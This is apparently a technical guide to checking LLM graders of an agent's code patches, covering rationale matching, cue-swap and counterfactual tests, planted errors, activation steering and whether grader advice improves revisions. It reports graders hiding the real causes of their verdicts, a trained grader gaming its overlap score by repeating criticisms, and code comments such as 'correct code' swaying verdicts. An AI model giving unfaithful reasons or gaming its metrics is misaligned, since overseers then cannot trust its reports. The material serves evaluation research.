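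Reasons are still worth collecting. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compared people's explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. A shared type of reasoning predicted a shared label better than a shared label predicted a shared type of reasoning. If the same holds for graders, matching reasons are better evidence of matching verdicts than the other way round.

A team with three engineers can measure its own human baseline by leaving out one engineer at a time, as in the test for replacing a person. Each time, the team matches that engineer's reasons with those of the other two, then does the same with the grader's reasons. If the engineers average 0.45 and the grader 0.40, the grader's reasons match the engineers' nearly as well as a colleague's do. The grader should give no more reasons than the engineer it replaces, because a model that writes five reasons has more chances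 of a match than a person who writes two.

### Good arguments for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) shows why, without a human reference, reading a grader's rationale to see whether it makes sense is a poor check. The paper's benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person compared the responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a rationale for each choice. Twelve models graded the same pairs.

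The researchers then gave people 390 of the models' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the prompt or the responses, and asked which verdict each one supported. When the grader's verdict was wrong (it differed from the human's), people said that 87% of the rationales supported the grader's verdict and 2% supported the human's. When the grader's verdict was correct, they said that 85% of the rationales supported it. The rationales for wrong verdicts were just as clear as those for correct ones, so a reader would have had no warning that a verdict was wrong.

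Rationales for correct verdicts covered more of the human's reasoning than rationales for wrong ones, averaging 36% to 39% compared with 21% to 23% on an automated measure. Some of this gap is inevitable, because an argument for response A will rarely include the reasons for preferring B. Mikhailov and colleagues didn't check the measure against human judgment.

They also tested the common advice to have a grader write a rationale before giving its verdict. They scored the verdicts by averaging the F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie". Asking for rationales raised this average by 1.4 points when one prompt covered all five criteria, but lowered it by 1.5 points when each criterion had its own prompt.

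The improvement came largely from three small models that had often failed to return a usable verdict. Six of the other nine did worse. Among the seven graders that reliably returned usable verdicts, rationales made no difference with the combined prompt and lowered results by 2.0 points with the separate ones. The largest loss was on truthfulness, averaging 4.6 points across all twelve graders when it had its own prompt. These effects are small and come from a single run of each model, but they give no reason to expect that asking a grader to explain its verdicts will improve them. Asking for a rationale is useful because it gives people something to check.

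### Sound reasons that the reference leaves out

A low match with the human's reasons doesn't always mean that the grader's reasons are bad. In one comparison from PRIMEAPE, two responses explain the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The human preferred A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose B, and the reason it gave was that A had confused the general benefits of online software with features that set one product apart from its competitors. The benchmark counts this as an error, but Gemini's argument is better than the human's if A really made that mistake. Only one person judged each pair, with a later review, so the benchmark can't show how many other people would have agreed with Gemini's choice.

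Splitting up human comments can also remove valid points. In the Thatcher case, one evaluator noted that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous when it split up the comments. When GPT-5 later graded the case, one of its reasons was that the response had overlooked Douglas Hurd. This point was relevant because it explained the user's mistake, but it could not earn credit because the evaluator's matching comment had been discarded.

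Lai and colleagues accept that several reasons may justify the same verdict, but argue that this matters little in practice. Strong graders such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely miss the reference reasons, so, they argue, good evaluators must be using the same logic. This would be more convincing if people had written the references. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, so the result shows that strong models often agree with Gemini 3 Pro, and the moral-judgment study found that strong models agree on reasons with each other far more than with people.

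It is better to have the engineer mark the grader's reasons after the engineer's own entry is locked. The engineer might, for example, mark the complaint about the long function as true but unimportant. The team can then report the share of the engineer's reasons that the grader found and the share of the grader's reasons that the engineer accepts. The second share would fall when the grader makes useless complaints, which rationale consistency doesn't count.

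### Checking the matcher

A model used to compare reasons is itself a grader that has to be validated. Wang and colleagues ran two checks. They replaced their usual matcher, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, and the graders' scores barely changed (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit). They also repeated the comparison on 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators. The graders ranked in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

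These results suggest that the ranking of graders doesn't depend much on the choice of matcher or dataset. But the results are averages over many cases, in which individual mistakes can cancel out. When Lai and colleagues compared matchers one rationale at a time on HelpSteer3, four open models agreed with Gemini 3 Pro with F1 scores of only 0.76 to 0.84. A team can therefore trust a grader's average more than the matcher's decision about a particular rationale.

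Two matchers can also make the same mistake, which comparing one model with the other can't reveal. Both might decide that "no test covers a damaged record" is close enough to "damaged payments disappear without a report", when an engineer would see a missing test and a serious fault as different problems.

The risk is probably greater in specialist fields. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), three models judged whether passages from human-rights cases were enough to conclude that a violation had occurred. The highest agreement between a model and a legal expert was a kappa of 0.40, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.05 to 0.71) because there were only 30 sets of passages. The models were older open ones, many of the passages were fragments picked out by a text classifier, and the task differed from matching two written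 reasons. Even so, the result is a good reason to have an expert check the matcher.

The engineer can check the matcher by matching 50 to 100 rationales by hand, without knowing which grader wrote them. The rationales should come from several graders, including any from the matcher's own developer, so that the check can reveal favouritism.

A grader can also raise its rationale consistency by using stock phrases. If most rejected patches hide failures, a grader that writes "this hides failures" on every patch will often match the engineer's reasons. To measure this effect, the team can pair each of the grader's rationales with the engineer's reasons for a different rejected patch and run the matcher again. If rationale consistency falls only from 0.40 to 0.35, the grader has mostly learned what the engineer tends to complain about and has shown little sign of finding the faults in a particular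 patch.

### Which graders these studies tested

The results on reasons come from models that are no longer the latest; the newest of them are Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT 5.2. PRIMEAPE appeared in November 2026, but its strongest graders were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Its researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol to help with code and editing, but didn't test either as a grader.

Newer graders probably give better reasons, since Lai and colleagues found that spurious correctness generally fell as models became more capable, but none of these studies shows how much better. A team that switches to a newer model should therefore rerun the comparison on its own cases, especially if it picks the smaller, cheaper version. Gemini 3 Flash and o3-mini chose nearly the same winners as their larger counterparts but gave much worse reasons.

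## Testing whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A grader can reject the payment patch because it lacks comments, yet give the engineer's reason, that damaged payments disappear without a report. This rationale is plausible, because it looks like a good reason for the verdict, but it isn't faithful, because the missing comments determined the verdict. It would still get full credit for rationale consistency, and reading it closely wouldn't expose the problem.

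Models can also write reasons to fit an answer they already have. In *JPO* (2026), a project on predicting criminal judgments, a model was given both the case and the correct judgment and had to write explanations for a smaller model to learn from. In early experiments, with no constraint on its reasoning, it worked backwards from the judgment. A grader that writes its rationale before its verdict may do the same if the verdict is in effect already fixed. Finding out requires changing the work and grading it again.

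### Changing something that should not matter

The first test uses a label that has nothing to do with quality:

1. Attach a label to each of two answers, for example that one dates from 2025 and the other from 1950.
2. Have the grader choose between them, then swap the labels and ask again, with the answers unchanged.
3. Count how often the choice follows the label, and how often the rationale mentions it.

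A team could run the grader on the payment patch twice, saying once that a senior engineer wrote it and once that an intern did. If the grader accepts the patch in the first run and rejects it in the second, but both rationales discuss only the error handling, then the rationales omit the stated author, which changed the verdict.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when it was labelled as newer and 42 times when it was labelled as older, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. With labels describing the author, GPT-4o favoured an "expert" over an "unknown" source by 18 points on the factual questions, and Gemini favoured a "human" over a language model by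 22 points on the stories. None of the models' rationales mentioned a label.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six graders and six kinds of label. These are some of the results:

| Labels | Grader | Task | Shift towards the first label (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New / old | GPT-4o | Factual | 30 | 0% |
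| New / old | Qwen3-235B | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| New / old | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Human / language model | Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Educated / uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Black / white author | Qwen3-235B | Factual | −3 | 46% |
| Male / female author | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | −6 | 0% |

Shifts averaged 23 points on stories and 18 on factual questions, and the graders mentioned the labels less often on stories (2% against 10%). All six graders are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

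Both papers describe the shift as the share of verdicts that changed, but they calculate a net difference. If 20 verdicts move towards a label and 20 move away from it, the shift is zero. So the small shifts for gender don't prove that gender labels had no effect on individual verdicts. A shift of 30 points on 100 pairs means at least 30 verdicts changed.

The last column also needs care, because it covers every rationale, not just those for verdicts that changed. Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity even though that label had almost no net effect, so a mention doesn't show that a label mattered. Counting mentions only where the verdict changed would be more informative. The zeros are still clear evidence, because GPT-4o changed at least 30 verdicts when only the dates differed and never gave the date as a reason.

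If the date or the expert influenced the verdict, the rationale should mention it, even where that influence might be reasonable. A science answer from 1950 may be out of date, and it can be sensible to trust an expert on a point one can't check. Recency is harder to justify as a reason to prefer a short story, which is where Claude 3 Haiku's shift reached 71 points.

Comments in code can change a model grader's verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on correct and incorrect solutions to beginners' programming problems. Adding the comment "correct code" raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of incorrect C++ programs from about 21% to 37%. A comment that described the wrong task cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Such comments still swayed the graders when the prompt told them to write test cases first.

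When a grader compares two patches, testers should give each patch the favourable label, such as "refined version", in turn. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found in *Bias in the Loop* that several such cues made code graders more accurate when they favoured the better program and much less accurate when they favoured the worse one. If testers always put the label on the better patch, they could mistake the grader's bias for an ability to judge code.

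### Cue invariance

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, turn the label test into a formal requirement called cue invariance. Let X be the texts, C the labels and other cues that aren't evidence, r the verdict and e the explanation. A grader is cue-invariant if

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X],

where φ is some measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording fits a label. In other words, changing the labels while the texts stay the same should affect neither the probability of each verdict nor, on average, what the explanations are like.

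They tested five small open models as graders of summaries under five conditions: no labels, true labels for the kind of system that wrote each summary, swapped labels, an official-looking badge that carried no information, and swapped labels followed by the true ones. In most experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality.

Graders that gave a direct verdict under the swapped labels changed it in 76% to 85% of cases once they saw the true ones. Tapwal and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure. The grader first writes notes with quotations for each criterion, can't edit them afterwards, and scores only from the notes. With this procedure, verdicts changed in 5% to 22% of cases. Part of this improvement probably comes from ties. Without labels, the note-taking graders called 82% to 94% of pairs equal, while the direct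 graders almost never called a pair equal.

The explanations also changed when the verdict stayed the same. Some of this may be rewording that any small change to a prompt can cause, so a team measuring this effect should compare it with the effect of a harmless edit to the instructions.

Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. For example, if the patch grader rejects every patch that lacks comments, it may ignore authors and dates and still give a false reason for its verdict. A grader that is swayed by authorship is not cue-invariant, but its rationale may still be faithful if it writes "I accepted this because a senior engineer wrote it."

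### Changing only what the rationale cites

The second test starts from the reason the grader gave. If the grader rejected the patch because it hides failures, restoring the error reporting should change the verdict, and adding comments should not. A team can make both edits separately and then together:

| Version of the patch | Engineer | Grader that objects to hidden failures | Grader that objects to missing comments |
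|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Comments added | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Error reporting restored | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Both changes | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The graders give different verdicts only on the two versions with a single change. An agent that tidies up the whole patch after a rejection would produce the last version, which both graders accept.

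If the verdict stays the same after someone fixes the stated fault, the rationale may still be true but incomplete. For example, the patch may also write card numbers to the log, which would be enough for rejection on its own. To find which faults are enough to cause the rejection, the team can start with a version that the grader accepts and put back each fault by itself.

Edits can also change more than the team intended. Restoring the error reporting makes the patch longer, and the grader may raise its score only because of the added length. A second edit that adds as many lines but leaves the failures hidden would control for this.

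The closest evidence comes from models that make decisions other than grading. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and asked again. Depending on the system, the decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who checked a sample of the edits found about 80% of them valid. Even if all the invalid edits were among the cases where the decision stayed the same, the best system would have changed its decision in only about 81% of the cases with valid edits (65 / 80).

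Telling one of these systems to give more complete reasons, by listing everything that would have to change for the patient to qualify, raised its rate from 48.9% to 57.7%. Many of its decisions still didn't follow from the reasons it gave.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a similar test on legal decisions by seven open models. They kept the facts of each case and replaced the statute or precedent with an unrelated one. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. Yet replacing the authority changed the verdict at most 22% of the time on one benchmark, and 30% to 77% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. A model that keeps its verdict may be reasoning sensibly from the facts, but then the authority it named did not determine the verdict.

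### Planting a known error

In the third test, the team puts a fault into good work and checks whether the grader rejects the result and names the fault. For the payment job, the team could take a sound patch that skips blank lines and reports every other unreadable record, then delete the line that reports them. Because the team made the change, it knows what is wrong and doesn't need a list of reasons from the engineer.

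*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, built from 2,092 questions in medicine, law, maths and other fields. GPT-4o wrote a flawed answer to each question, planting one of four kinds of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, a claim with its hedges removed, or a missing condition, such as a circumstance in which a drug is unsafe. Seven graders compared the flawed answers with correct ones. When a grader chose the correct answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the grader's rationale named the planted error.

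Claude accepted 622 of 700 such rationales. A human annotator reviewed the 78 it rejected and judged that 10 did name the error, which leaves 68, or about 10% of correct verdicts, with the wrong reason or none. The annotator could see Claude's decisions, which may have influenced the review. On a harder set of questions, the share of correct verdicts that named the error ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Those samples were too small to rank the graders, and the 95% interval for Gemini ran from 11% to 78%.

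The results for missing conditions are the most relevant to the payment patch, because its problem is a report that no longer appears. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on the harder set (89.7%), but chose correctly on only 59.2% of the comparisons with a missing condition. On a second hard set, which the researchers built without looking at the graders' mistakes, the corresponding figures were 76.3% and 36.7%. A team that plants only visible mistakes, such as a wrong variable name, could easily overestimate how well its grader will notice a missing safeguard.

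A grader may name the planted error without having based its verdict on it. The flawed answer may also read less smoothly, and the grader could decide on that basis and still mention the error. Grading the same patch before and after planting the error is a safer test. If the grader accepts the first version, rejects the second and names the error, that is good evidence that the error decided the verdict, at least for that patch.

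### Looking inside the grader

All of these tests use only a grader's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inside the Unfair Judge* with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. The models scored the same answers with and without irrelevant cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Such notes lowered Llama's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale.

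Each type of cue moved the activations in a characteristic direction. When the researchers added that direction to the activations for an unlabelled answer, the score changed as though the cue were there. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue returned the score almost to normal. A random change of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result wasn't due to disturbing the model in general.

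Llama's activations also helped predict which answers would lose at least a point because of a cue. On three benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used to find the directions, a simple formula based on the activations had an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model that saw only the text reached about 0.63, but it hadn't been trained on this grader's mistakes, which may explain part of the gap.

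Activations can reveal a suspicious score from one version of a case, whereas a label test needs two versions of every case. Changing the activations also avoids text edits that accidentally change something else. A team could find the direction in the activations that separates patches with comments from patches without them, then shift the activations along it while the grader assesses the payment patch. If the rejection became an acceptance, the lack of comments would be a likely cause of the rejection, regardless of the stated rationale.

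Xu and colleagues didn't test rationales, since their standard prompt asked for a score without reasoning. They point out that steering a score along a direction shows that the direction is enough to change the score, but not that the model normally uses that direction when scoring. The method requires access to the weights, so most teams can't use it on a commercial grader, and it finds directions only for cues that someone thought to include.

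### Cues nobody tried, and people's own explanations

That last limit applies to the label test too. A grader that ignores author, date and length may still favour patches that use a familiar library. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) partly automates the search for such features. A language model reads a few inputs and proposes features that might affect the decision. The system then adds or removes each feature and keeps those that shift decisions but rarely appear among the stated reasons.

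They applied it to models deciding on job candidates, loans and university admissions. In one loan application, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model judged the applicant's debt too high in one response and outweighed by good credit in the other. It didn't give religion as a reason in either response. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference that a test with 100 cases would usually miss.

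The search also found features that earlier researchers hadn't tested on these tasks, such as how formally the applicant wrote. But it can find only what the language model proposes. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features, the method detected 85% of these biases.

People's explanations of their own choices have similar faults. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

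The engineer's stated reasons may therefore be unfaithful too, and it would be unfair to hold the grader to a higher standard. A team can give the engineer the same edited patches, mixed with ordinary ones to make the edits less obvious. If fixing the stated fault changes the engineer's verdict 80% of the time and the grader's 75% of the time, the grader's reasons are about as good a guide to its verdicts as the engineer's. If the engineer accepts the payment patch once it has comments, the reason in the human reference needs correcting, rather than the grader's.

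## Checking the advice the grader gives the agent

A grader can reject the payment patch for the same reason as the engineer and still give the agent bad advice, such as to copy card numbers into the log. Its advice therefore needs a separate check.

A team can check the grader's advice in three ways. It can measure how much the grader's recommendations overlap with the ones the engineer wrote independently. It can show the engineer the grader's recommendations and ask which are acceptable. Or it can have the agent follow the advice and ask the engineer to judge the result without knowing whose advice it was.

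### One set of advice, three results

Suppose the engineer makes three recommendations for the payment patch before seeing anything from the grader: report every record the job can't read, catch only parsing errors, and add a test with a damaged record. The grader makes four: add comments, catch only parsing errors, add a test with a damaged record, and split the function in two.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give formulas for comparing a grader's criticisms with a human's. (This is a different team from the one that built MetaJudge.) The formulas work equally well for recommendations:

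precision = matches / number of the grader's recommendations

recall = matches / number of the engineer's recommendations

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two recommendations match, so precision is 2 / 4 = 0.5, recall is 2 / 3 = 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. Useless additions, such as splitting the function, lower precision but don't affect recall or rationale consistency.

The matching rules can change the result a lot. The matcher counts only points important enough to justify the verdict on their own, and if the human named a fatal error, nothing else in the human's list counts. In the payment patch, the fatal error is that payments vanish, so the only recommendation that counts is to report unreadable records. The grader didn't recommend this, so its F1 drops from 0.57 to 0.

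Endorsement, the share of the grader's recommendations that the engineer accepts, makes the grader look best. The engineer accepts three of the four recommendations (the comments, the narrower handler and the new test) and rejects splitting the function as pointless. The acceptance rate is 75%, even though the recommendations leave out the one change the patch needs.

The agent follows all four recommendations to test the grader's advice. The handler now catches only parsing errors, but it still discards them. The new test feeds the job a damaged record and passes because the job finishes. Payments still go missing, and the engineer rejects the patch.

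The result for one patch could be due to chance, so the team repeats the test on 100 rejected patches. The agent revises each patch three times from the same starting point: once knowing only that the engineer rejected it, once with the grader's advice, and once with the engineer's.

| Advice the agent received | Revisions the engineer accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 100 |
| The grader's | 45 of 100 |
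| The engineer's | 75 of 100 |

The grader's advice adds 15 acceptances and the engineer's adds 45, so the grader provides about a third of the benefit of human advice. The agent would have succeeded about 30 times on a second attempt without advice, and a team that didn't have the first row might credit the grader with all 45 successes. The team also needs the last row to tell whether the other 55 failures came from poor advice or from an agent that can't fix the code even with good advice.

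With 100 patches, the 15-point gain is still uncertain. Its 95% interval is about 2 to 28 points if the two sets of revisions are treated as separate samples, although comparing the results patch by patch usually narrows it. The judge should see the revisions in random order and without labels. Engineers may still recognise their own advice in the code, so it is better for a colleague who applies the same standard to judge the revisions.

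The outcome test comes closest to measuring what the team wants to know, but it can miss problems with the advice. A strong agent may notice the vanishing payments by itself, which makes bad advice look harmless until someone switches to a weaker agent. The test also gives one result for all the advice together, so it doesn't show which recommendation helped. And if the engineer accepts the revision, the test won't show that the agent wasted time on comments and a split function, though low precision would.

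### How far to trust an overlap score

A model usually does the matching, which seems easier than judging criticism directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared each critique's main points with a human's, but with only 36 when it had no human reference. For GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, the figures were 42 with the reference and 24, about chance, without it. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to justify paying people to write the reference.

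A grader can also inflate its overlap. When the researchers trained a grader to maximise recall, it produced too many criticisms and did worse on benchmarks. Switching to F1 helped for a while, but with long training the grader began repeating the same criticism. The researchers then had the matcher score any critique that repeats itself as zero.

As with reasons, a low overlap doesn't prove that the advice is bad, because the engineer may have left out a good recommendation.

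### Accepting advice is easier than thinking of it

*Judging the Judges* (2026) is an example of an endorsement study. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini evaluated 12 units of American school science material against nine items of the EQuIP rubric, giving a score and a written rationale for each item. Two experts in science education then marked whether they agreed with the models' evaluations.

According to ZDNet Korea, the experts accepted 69.6% of the scores, 86.1% of the reasons and 82.5% of the suggestions for improvement. (The article credits Claude and ChatGPT with helping to write it, so the figures deserve a check against the full study before anyone relies on them.) The results differed sharply between models:

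| Grader | Average score (0–3) | Scores accepted | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.3% |

Claude's scores were far too harsh by the experts' standards, but the experts accepted its suggestions about as often as the other models'. A team that measured only verdict agreement would have discarded a grader whose advice experts liked. Checking only the advice would also be a mistake, because in a loop where the agent revises its work until the grader passes it, a grader this harsh would keep sending back good lessons with reasonable-sounding suggestions.

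Gemini's 87.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that gave every unit full marks, a 3, would have done about as well. The researchers deliberately chose high-quality units from established programmes, and Gemini gave nearly all of them full marks. That choice also limits what the 82.5% can show, because we can't tell whether a grader would notice a serious fault if the material has none.

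The main problem, though, is that people can accept advice they would not have given themselves. Suppose a lesson could benefit from any of 20 sensible changes, and the expert and the grader each suggest four. If both choose at random from the 20, they will share 0.8 suggestions on average (4 × 4 / 20), an overlap of 20%. Yet the expert would accept all four of the grader's suggestions, because all 20 changes are sensible, so the same grader would score 20% on overlap and 100% on acceptance.

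Experts can also accept a suggestion without saying whether it should come before other changes. "Add an example," for instance, improves almost any lesson a little. The form also has no place to note what is missing. And experts who read the model's reasoning first may come to share it, as happened with the crowd workers who saw GPT-4's labels.

The two experts didn't always agree with each other either. ZDNet Korea reports kappas between them of about 0.29 for physical science, 0.47 for life science and 0.49 for earth science. In one lesson, third-graders built balanced sculptures from everyday materials. One expert gave it full marks for encouraging inquiry, and the other gave it 1 because it seemed closer to an art activity. An acceptance rate averaged over both experts doesn't describe either one's standard.

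Endorsement is still a useful filter. If the engineer rejects half of the grader's recommendations as wrong or harmful, the team can tell without an outcome test that the agent shouldn't follow them.

### A true reason and a second refusal

Advice can be accurate, relevant and acceptable to an expert, and still not work for the person who follows it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B, given the rules and the application in its prompt, explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit.

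This is true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, with the request itself unchanged, would reverse the decision. To write this exactly, let x be the facts of the case and D the rule system, so that D(x) = deny. Let Δ be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define what the person is asking for. The explanation has recourse validity if there is a case y with

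D(y) = allow, where y differs from x only in the facts in Δ.

The facts that define the request don't count because changing them means asking for something else. For example, learning that a different kind of aid would be available doesn't help a student who wants a Pell grant.

Whether one true reason is enough depends on how the rules combine. A set of facts is a reason if it is enough by itself for a denial and would not be enough with any fact removed. An explanation has recourse validity exactly when Δ includes at least one fact from every reason. If Δ misses a reason entirely, all the facts in that reason stay the same, and so does the denial. If Δ includes a fact from every reason, the unchanged facts don't contain a complete reason, so they can't force a denial, and some new values for the facts in Δ will lead to approval.

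The family's two reasons, its assets and its home, share no facts, so an explanation that gives only one of them must fail. If the reasons overlapped, giving one could be enough. Suppose a system blocks a user because the user isn't on the team and the file is private, and also because the user isn't on the team and the file is locked. Joining the team removes both reasons.

To see how common the problem is, Arunkumar rebuilt seven real rule systems as programs. Four control access to software resources, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95% of denials with two or more reasons could not be reversed by addressing any single reason. The exception was a system whose reasons shared a fact about the user's role. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants.

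Twenty language models then explained denials from these systems. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have left the person still denied after acting on them. When a denial had several reasons, the five strongest models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, offered recourse in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smallest models did so in 23% to 70%. The strongest models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons.

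### Asking a grader whether the advice would work

Arunkumar also had three models grade the explanations. Each grader saw the case, the rules and the explanation. It rated from 1 to 5 whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts named as reasons would get the request approved. The table shows how well each rating separates explanations that offer recourse from those that don't, measured by AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

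| Grader | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked whether the reasons were true, the graders gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5, including some that would lead to a second refusal. GPT-6 Luna could identify the explanations that would lead to a second refusal almost perfectly, but only when asked about the outcome. Qwen3.8 27B couldn't identify them reliably with either question, so a team that wants to use the outcome question should test its own grader first.

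A general question about quality did nearly as well as the outcome question when it was asked right after the outcome question. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate call, the AUC of its quality ratings on the same explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Answering the outcome question first had apparently made the grader take consequences into account when rating quality.

Recourse validity is also a generous standard. An explanation meets it if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if the explanation recommends a different change. Arunkumar therefore had three smaller models tell people exactly what to change, and reran the rules with those changes. More than 80% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but between 25% and 34% had recourse validity, and only 17% to 21% led to approval when followed as written.

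Asking these models what the person should change didn't improve recourse validity, but asking the open models to name every rule behind the denial raised it by 0.14 to 0.61 for all 14 that had scored below 0.90. However, most of the smaller ones also cited more irrelevant facts.

### What carries over to grading

Arunkumar tested explanations of rule-based decisions. A code review isn't rule-based, because no program can compute what the engineer will accept. Some faults are also matters of degree, and an agent that fixes one fault can introduce another. Arunkumar's percentages therefore don't transfer to grading, but the same reasoning applies whenever several faults would each be enough for rejection, and the advice has to deal with all of them.

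Suppose the payment patch discards damaged records and writes card numbers to the log. The grader flags only the discarded records and recommends reporting them. Its reason is true, and the engineer shares it. The reason also passes the editing tests for faithfulness if the team runs them on versions without the card numbers. The engineer would readily endorse the recommendation. But when the agent follows it, the engineer rejects the revision because it still logs card numbers.

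A grader that names only one fault at a time can use up all the attempts in a revision loop. If a patch has four independent faults and the grader names one per round, three rounds of revision still leave one fault in place. It is worth telling the grader to list every fault that would justify rejection by itself before any minor complaints.

Before the agent gets the advice, the team can also ask the grader whether the engineer would accept the patch if the agent made exactly the changes advised. I expect this to work less well than it did for GPT-6 Luna, which had the complete rules in its prompt.

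Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model in the study, offered recourse in 97% of cases when it was given the rules and in 58% when it wasn't. A short rubric gives the grader only part of the engineer's standard, so the team should check the grader's advice against cases where the agent made the suggested changes and the engineer judged the result.

### Whether the revisions get better

Studies of actual revisions have had mixed results on whether a grader's advice helps, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers compared the revisions with.

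*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the most demanding comparison. Its benchmark, JETTS, covers maths, coding and following instructions. An agent writes an answer, a grader rates and criticises it, and the agent revises it up to nine times. The grader then picks the best version. The advice counted as useful only if this version beat both the agent's first answer and the answer that the same grader picked from ten independent attempts.

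None of the six graders gave advice that made the revised answers better, on average, than both the first answer and the one picked from ten attempts. The benchmark divides the performance of the revised answers by that of each alternative and keeps the lower ratio, so anything above 1 is a success. The averages ranged from 0.94 to just under 1. On any given dataset, revising could beat one of the alternatives, but never both by a meaningful amount. The grader often picked the original answer as the final version.

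Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the revisions to find out why. Some graders gave wrong answers high scores because the answers were easy to follow, so nothing prompted the agent to correct them. Others criticized minor points of style in correct answers, and the agent sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one in response. The advice to add comments to the payment patch is the same kind of mistake. These graders were small or medium-sized models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about today's graders. Ten fresh attempts are still the right comparison for a team deciding whether advice is worth using.

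In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a grader's advice raised average scores in all eight combinations of two small agents, two graders and two question sets (200 medical and 200 science questions). The gains ranged from 1.1 to 22.8 points. The grader read the agent's answer and the rubric, then chose one to three hints from a list of eight, such as checking the facts or covering every part of the question. In a separate call without the rubric, it turned the hints into specific feedback, so that it couldn't copy the rubric into its feedback. The agent then revised its answer once.

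But Zhang and colleagues compared the revisions only with the first answer, and not with revisions made without advice, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt. In the patch example, that mistake would make a gain of 15 look like a gain of 45. In Zhang and colleagues' study, having the grader pick the best of four answers gained an average of 7.8 points, so part of the benefit was available without advice. The study also didn't have people judge the revisions.

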